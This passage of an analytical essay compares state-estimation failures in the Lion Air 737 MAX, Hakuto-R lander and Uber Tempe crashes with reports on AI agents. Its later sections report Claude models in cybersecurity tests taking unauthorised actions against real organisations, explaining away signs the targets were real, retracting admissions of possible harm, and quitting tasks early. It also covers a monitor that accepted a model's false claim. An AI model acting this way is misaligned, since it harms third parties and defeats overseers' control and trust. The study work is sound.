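| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 units | 93 lb |

By 23:31:46, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. MCAS activated once more at 23:31:53, a second before the flight data ended.

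MCAS kept issuing nose-down commands because the sensor error was a constant offset. With a working sensor, lowering the nose would have reduced the measured angle until MCAS stopped. On this flight, the reading remained too high even when the true angle was below zero. In the log, MCAS usually started again about five seconds after the crew released the trim switch, so their corrections only interrupted it.

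Comparing the two sensors would have revealed the disagreement before take-off. KNKT, as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, said relying on a single sensor made MCAS vulnerable to a wrong reading. The design also relied on the pilots as the safeguard. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Boeing assumed a crew would deal with a malfunction within three seconds, although the Lion Air crew did not know the system existed. Boeing also never tested repeated activations in a simulator. On flight 610, the first nose-up trim came 11 seconds after the first automatic command.

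On 10 March 2019, MCAS again acted on readings from a faulty left sensor, this time on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people on board died. The left sensor read about 59 degrees higher than the right one. Boeing's redesign, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in November 2020, compares the readings from both sensors. If they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up, MCAS stays off. The redesign also limits MCAS to one activation each time the measured angle becomes too high.

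### The flight before the accident

The Lion Air aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the previous evening with the same 21-degree error. That crew used the cut-out switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric trim, and landed safely. The captain reported that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, but did not mention the stall warning, the use of the switches or the difficulty of controlling the aircraft. The engineers in Jakarta therefore flushed the air-pressure system and cleaned an electrical connector. Their tests passed, and they released the aircraft.

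The error had begun on 28 October, when an engineer in Denpasar replaced the original left sensor because of an intermittent fault in its wiring that appeared at low temperatures. The spare came from another aircraft, whose operator had removed it in 2017 after speed and altitude faults. The installation instructions required a test, which the engineer said the sensor passed. He did not record the readings, and KNKT established that the photographs he supplied of the test display showed a different aircraft.

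Boeing and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later installed a sensor with a deliberate error of 33 degrees, and it failed the same test. KNKT concluded that the test could also have detected an error of 21 degrees, but could not determine whether the engineer had carried it out successfully. Searchers never found the sensor itself.

### One threshold, two kinds of error

Like the filters described earlier, Hakuto-R's software rejected readings that differed too much from its estimate, but the threshold was too low for the terrain. MCAS had no such test, so it accepted any reading, however much it differed from the other sensor's.

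In a simple model of the trade-off, a lander compares its altimeter reading with its expected altitude once per landing. The difference between the two is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre if the altimeter is sound and 5 kilometres if it is faulty. These figures are illustrative and do not come from ispace. The last two columns count both kinds of mistake, rejecting a sound sensor and accepting a faulty one.

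| Reject if the gap exceeds | Sound sensors rejected | Faulty sensors accepted | Mistakes per 1,000 landings if 1 sensor in 1,000 is faulty | Mistakes per 1,000 landings if 1 in 10 is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 32% | 16% | 317 | 301 |
| 2 km | 4.6% | 31% | 46 | 72 |
| 3 km | 0.27% | 45% | 3.1 | 48 |
| 4 km | 0.006% | 58% | 0.6 | 58 |
| No limit | 0% | 100% | 1.0 | 100 |

When faults are rare, a strict test causes more mistakes than it prevents, because working sensors greatly outnumber faulty ones. If one sensor in 1,000 is faulty, a threshold of 3 kilometres leads to three times as many mistakes as having no test. If one in ten is faulty, 3 kilometres is the best threshold in the table.

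A fixed threshold can also become wrong when conditions change. If rougher ground tripled the standard deviation for working sensors, a 3-kilometre threshold would reject 32 per cent of them instead of 0.27 per cent. ispace's change of landing site had this kind of effect because the software did not allow for the crater rim.

The harm each mistake does depends on what the system can do without the sensor, although the table weights both mistakes equally. The 737 MAX could fly without MCAS, as the Denpasar crew had in effect shown by switching off the electric trim. Switching MCAS off whenever the sensors disagreed was therefore a relatively safe fallback, and a low threshold for doing so made sense. Hakuto-R had no comparable fallback. Without its rangefinder, it had to land using an inertial estimate that it could no longer correct, so it needed strong evidence before rejecting the sensor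 permanently.

Rejecting the rangefinder's readings temporarily would have been less risky. After the lander passed the rim, the readings should have fallen in step with its descent, which would have been a reason to trust them again. Checking whether readings match the vehicle's motion would not have caught the Lion Air fault, because the left sensor followed the aircraft's movements with a nearly constant offset. The filter consistency tests described earlier can also miss such a bias, and finding it may take a second instrument. Comparing two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, but MCAS could have switched off without that information.

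### Tempe: a changing label and a delayed response

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the car.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the driving software predicted where other road users would go. The software used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to detect objects and classify each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or unknown object. It assigned a goal to most classes. For example, it normally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It combined this goal with the object's previous positions to predict its path. But whenever it changed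 an object's class, it stopped using the object's previous positions. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour, and the investigators reconstructed this timeline from its data:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
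| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating several times | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second hold on braking begins |
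| 0.2 | Bicycle | The hold ends; the car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The software had never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

The software applied certainty equivalence to a category: it treated each new class as certain, although several changes within about a second were a sign that the classification was unreliable. The woman's successive positions would still have shown that she was moving across the road, regardless of how the software classified her. Because the software discarded those positions, an error in her class caused an error in her predicted path.

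Uber's software capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. The NTSB's figures indicate that, within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that moment, the software was still predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. It recognised the emergency about one second later, 4.4 seconds after the first detection and 1.2 seconds before impact.

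### What a second of checking costs

Uber called the one-second hold "action suppression". The hold applied when the car needed to brake harder or more abruptly than the limits allowed. During the hold, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to intervene. Uber told the investigators it had introduced the hold because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres.

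False alarms can also do harm, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed sudden braking.

When the hold began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. To stop in that distance, it would have had to brake at about 8.4 metres per second squared from the first instant. This was above Uber's limit of 7 but below the average of about 9 that the police estimated the car could achieve on that road. Braking within Uber's limit could still have reduced the impact speed, as this calculation from the recorded speeds shows:

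| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed on reaching the point of impact |
|---|---|
| No emergency braking, as happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at the limit then in force | 30 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at the limit Uber adopted after the crash | 22 mph |
| 7 m/s² immediately | 18 mph |

Uber had also programmed the car not to brake hard if its permitted braking could not prevent the collision, so removing only the hold would not have triggered emergency braking. It would have started the alert and the gradual slowdown one second earlier. The operator looked back at the road about one second before impact, so an earlier alert might have helped a little.

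The car could have begun to brake during the check and released the brakes if the alarm proved false. Even moderate braking would have given the pedestrian more time to move out of the way.

Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off in automated mode. One reason was that the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour.

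After the crash, Uber removed the hold, allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the impact and not prevent it, and kept an object's previous positions when the system reclassified it. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, so the result does not show whether false alarms would have increased at 45 miles per hour.

### What accident investigations can establish

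Investigators can trace an error through software, maintenance, training and management. Experiments on a controller usually leave out these connections. KNKT's report links a sensor fault to an unrecorded installation test, an incomplete report from the previous crew, and a handover in the cockpit. Bellamy (2019) counts 89 findings in the 322-page report and notes that it does not attribute the accident to one cause alone.

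Naming a main cause involves judgement. The NTSB's probable cause for the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. An engineer could use the same timeline to argue that the path prediction was the main fault. Albright (2019), in *Case Study Lion Air 610*, worries that blaming the aircraft's design could hide the need for better pilot training. Both explanations can be correct, because either a better design or a different response from the crew might have prevented the crash.

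The evidence may also be incomplete, or come from companies that know their systems best but have an interest in the conclusions. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) reports that 31 pages were missing from the aircraft's October maintenance logs. ispace investigated its own lander. Uber supplied the data for the Tempe timeline. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the agency's working group on the car's automation included one member each from Uber and Volvo.

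Investigators seldom study harmless errors, but the NTSB does report that Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If the runs were independent and equally risky, one death in 50,000 runs would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 in 2 million to 1 in 9,000 for the true rate. Even this range is an unreliable estimate of Uber's overall risk, because the route attracted attention only after the death. A better measure of the software's reliability would be the share of people crossing between crosswalks whose paths it misjudged. Operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely, but the report doesn't count those encounters.

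The same gap limits any judgement of ispace's rejection rule. One crash shows that the rule can cause a lander with a working altimeter to crash, but not how many landers with broken altimeters a similar rule would save. The two Lion Air flights with the misaligned sensor allow a rare comparison, since one landed safely and the other crashed. They show that the sensor error did not make a crash inevitable, but two flights are too few to estimate how likely a crash was.

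Missed warnings are easier to recognize after an accident. After the crash, ispace knew to simulate the crater rim, but before launch the rim was one of many possible sources of trouble. Proposed remedies also benefit from hindsight, because engineers usually test them on the accident that prompted them. Uber reported that, in simulation, its software from September 2018 would have identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and avoided her. That version included several changes, so it is unclear from the simulation which of them mattered. Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors. The companies would also have to run each system on ordinary drives and count how often it braked unnecessarily to find out whether it was safer overall.

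## Reports on AI agents that misjudged their own circumstances

The lander acted on a wrong estimate of altitude, the airliner on a wrong estimate of an angle, and the car on a wrong estimate of a pedestrian's path. Two companies have reported AI agents that misjudged their own situation, including how much room they had left to work in and whether they were being tested. The companies were able to change what the agent read and see whether its actions changed, which is seldom possible after a crash.

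### Work cut short with room to spare

A language model can refer to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's window holds the task, the agent's own output and the results of every program it has run. Cognition sells a software-writing agent called Devin, which it rebuilt around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to judge that its window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Its estimates of how many tokens (units of text) remained were "very precise" but consistently too low. The laboratory agents that underestimated the remaining work, by contrast, persisted too long.

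Cognition first put reminders at the start of the prompt. These did not stop the early finishes, so it added more at the end. It then enabled a context window of 1 million tokens but capped use at 200,000, which worked well.

Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, documentation from October 2025, suggests how this worked. At the start of a conversation, Anthropic's interface gives Sonnet 4.5 the size of its window, and after each use of a tool it reports how many tokens are left. If Devin's model received these messages, the change would have affected them as follows:

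| Tokens used | Truly left under the cap | Reported left, 200,000 window | Reported left, 1 million window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 950,000 |
| 150,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 850,000 |
| 190,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 810,000 |

The change therefore offset the model's tendency to stop early by making the reported figure 800,000 tokens too high, rather than by correcting the model's information. This was workable because Cognition enforced the real limit outside the model and kept its own system for summarising the history. Cognition does not explain why the model guessed too low when the reported count was right. The model may have had to guess between reports.

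The result suggests that the estimate caused the early finishes. The apparent size of the window changed, but the model and the number of tokens it could actually use did not. If the model had stopped early because the tasks were too hard, or because it handled long histories poorly, extra room it never used should have made no difference. This is close to the direct test that the contract and budget experiments lacked.

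However, this was not a controlled experiment. Cognition does not report how many tasks went unfinished before and after the change, or whether it compared the same tasks. The added reminders may have contributed, and the larger-window version may have differed in other ways. The model may also have reacted directly to a small number in a message, without forming any separate estimate. A better test would randomly assign the same tasks to the two window sizes, keep the cap, and have graders judge the work without knowing the window size.

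### Later models and remaining context

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied six models solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. A panel of language models identified attempts in which a model claimed that the task was too large for it. For the same model and number of disks, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when such claims appeared. Models that made these claims overestimated the tokens they had used by about 24 per cent, while the others underestimated by 19 per cent. The researchers asked for these estimates only after each attempt, so the results do not show that a wrong estimate made a model give up.

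Sonnet 4.5 gave up in this way in only 10.7 per cent of its failures, compared with 73.4 per cent for the older Sonnet 3.7. The puzzle therefore offers little support for Cognition's account of Sonnet 4.5, although it could not detect a model that cut its work short without saying why.

Igbinedion and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model on correct solutions, but removed solutions containing such claims from one copy's training set. The copy trained on the filtered set solved 83 per cent of held-out five-disk puzzles, compared with 47 per cent for the other copy and 77 per cent for the untrained model. The filtering clearly mattered, but the gain over the untrained model was small.

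An engineer at Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early. Summarising its history did not fix this, so the engineer's program had to start a fresh agent with handover notes. Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing this, and the engineer dropped the restarts. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, *Context windows*, many newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, do not receive the automatic token count. The documentation does not explain why.

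Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, gave four newer models a live indicator of context usage and a command for replacing old history with a summary. When the instructions said to consider summarising only at 85 per cent of the limit, most models first summarised at about that point. Without that instruction, and with a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically first summarised at 29 per cent and Opus 5.5 at 16 per cent. At this limit and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro then scored about 8 points lower than when the surrounding program decided when to summarise. Opus 5.5 showed no comparable loss.

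Devoto and colleagues call this "context anxiety", Cognition's term, but the cause may differ. These models could see from the indicator how much room they had, so they did not need to guess. They may have overestimated what the task still required, or training may have taught them to keep their histories short. Kimi K3's developers, for example, penalised overly long runs. With a 64,000-token limit, Opus 5.5 usually answered when warned that space was running out, while the other models mostly summarised and carried on. The warning was accurate, so answering early was a questionable decision based on a correct estimate of the remaining space.

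### A false statement in the prompt

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that across six of 141,006 runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Each model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target's computers. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the environment knew about it.

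The false statement acted like a faulty sensor reading. If there is no internet, any outside system that the model reaches must belong to the exercise. This was a reasonable starting point, because such tests often include realistic details. The models then differed in how they dealt with contrary evidence:

| Model | Response to signs that the target was real | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Recognised a real company but treated it as part of the exercise | Continued |
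| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Considered that the internet might be real, then dismissed the idea | Continued |
| Internal research model, the newest (one run) | Ran tests and concluded that it was in a replica; later recognised a real company | Stopped |

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that its planned step would be a real and unacceptable attack if the internet was real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the identity of the sites it visited, although they were genuine. It also took the year on the computers' clocks, 2026, as a sign of staging, although the date was correct. The year may have looked wrong because a model's training data end before its release. A real computer would show the true date, and a careful simulation could too, so the date was no reason to favour a simulation.

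An agent can explain away any amount of evidence that the internet is real if it assumes that a simulation would copy the internet perfectly. Suppose it trusts the prompt and starts with a 1 per cent probability that the internet is real. Ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would raise the probability to 91 per cent. If the agent assumes a perfect copy, each sign is equally likely in both cases, and the probability stays at 1 per cent. The research model came close to this position when it spent about 50,000 tokens on the question and concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet.

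Mythos 5 was mistaken about its environment, but Anthropic judged that the lengths the agent went to fell short of ideal behaviour "regardless of what it believed". Anthropic also said that checking internet access before the tests, or monitoring them live, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

### Whether the stated belief caused the actions

In September 2026, Anthropic published a longer assessment that reported a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. In July, Anthropic had attributed the conduct mainly to a false belief about the environment. It now said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said. Its new explanation was that the models interpreted evidence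 in ways that favoured continuing, and kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic showed each result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be real, whereas the model had clearly labelled only 1 per cent as real during the run. Part of this gap is expected, because the copies had not read the prompt's false statement and had to answer a direct question. Anthropic therefore changed the evidence within the run and let the model continue from there. At one decision point, signs of a real system made the model more likely to say that its target might be real, raising the share of continuations in which it did so from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed near 45 per cent.

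A large change in what Mythos 5 said about its operating conditions made no clear difference to what it did, whereas in Cognition's case changing the apparent condition changed the behaviour. Mythos 5 abandoned its original route every time only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live system on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of continuations. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent when given three turns earlier.

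The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it first appeared. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every further ten actions, half of such runs would stop within about 120 actions. If the model's decisions were strongly correlated, some runs might never stop. Replacing the company's name with a fictitious one reduced the rate to zero, so the evidence that the company was real did affect the decision, but weakly.

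Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the exercise permitted it to act against that company, which shows that correctly estimating whether a target is real is not sufficient. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised this, the model continued much less often. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which it was deliberately given internet access.

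The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in how companies procure and run evaluations, since one partner built all four tests. Proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it would not have changed how the models weighed evidence. Anthropic's account of the models' reasoning is a report on its own models, and it relies heavily on other models to grade the transcripts. The company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

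### What a small chance of reality should decide

Under the earlier rule for falling back, the agent should stop unless the chance that the target is real is below about 0.1 per cent, if the damage from proceeding against a real target is 1,000 times as bad as the score lost by stopping in a test. The table gives the average losses in units of that score. Stopping loses the score only if the target is part of a test.

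| Chance that the target is real | Proceed | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1 |

Anthropic paused Mythos 5's run near the decision to proceed and asked for this probability. In one answer, the model gave 5 per cent. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to between 1 and 2 per cent, or less. On these assumptions, the revision should not have mattered, because even at 1 per cent, the expected loss from proceeding is about ten times that from stopping. Proceeding would be better only if the damage were less than 99 times as bad as the lost score. When Anthropic put similar questions at other points where the model had admitted some chance of harm, the model withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent.

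Small probabilities also add up over many runs. If an agent proceeded in each of 141,006 runs, and the true probability that its target was real was 0.1 per cent each time, it would act against about 141 real targets.

An agent that stops at the slightest doubt could make realistic tests impossible and lead evaluators to underestimate its abilities. Evaluators can reduce this risk by naming the systems that belong to the exercise and by letting the agent stop without losing its score. Anthropic tried the second approach with the research model, whose original target had shut down partway through the run. It edited the instructions to offer a penalty-free way to end a broken task, and in every replay the model took this exit within four turns of losing the target. When the replay began later, at the point where the model was debating whether the internet was real, it took the exit within ten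 turns only 40 per cent of the time.

In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The test therefore cannot show how they would act if they said the same of a real environment.

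A safeguard that relies on the agent's own account can repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's repeated claim that the environment was simulated.
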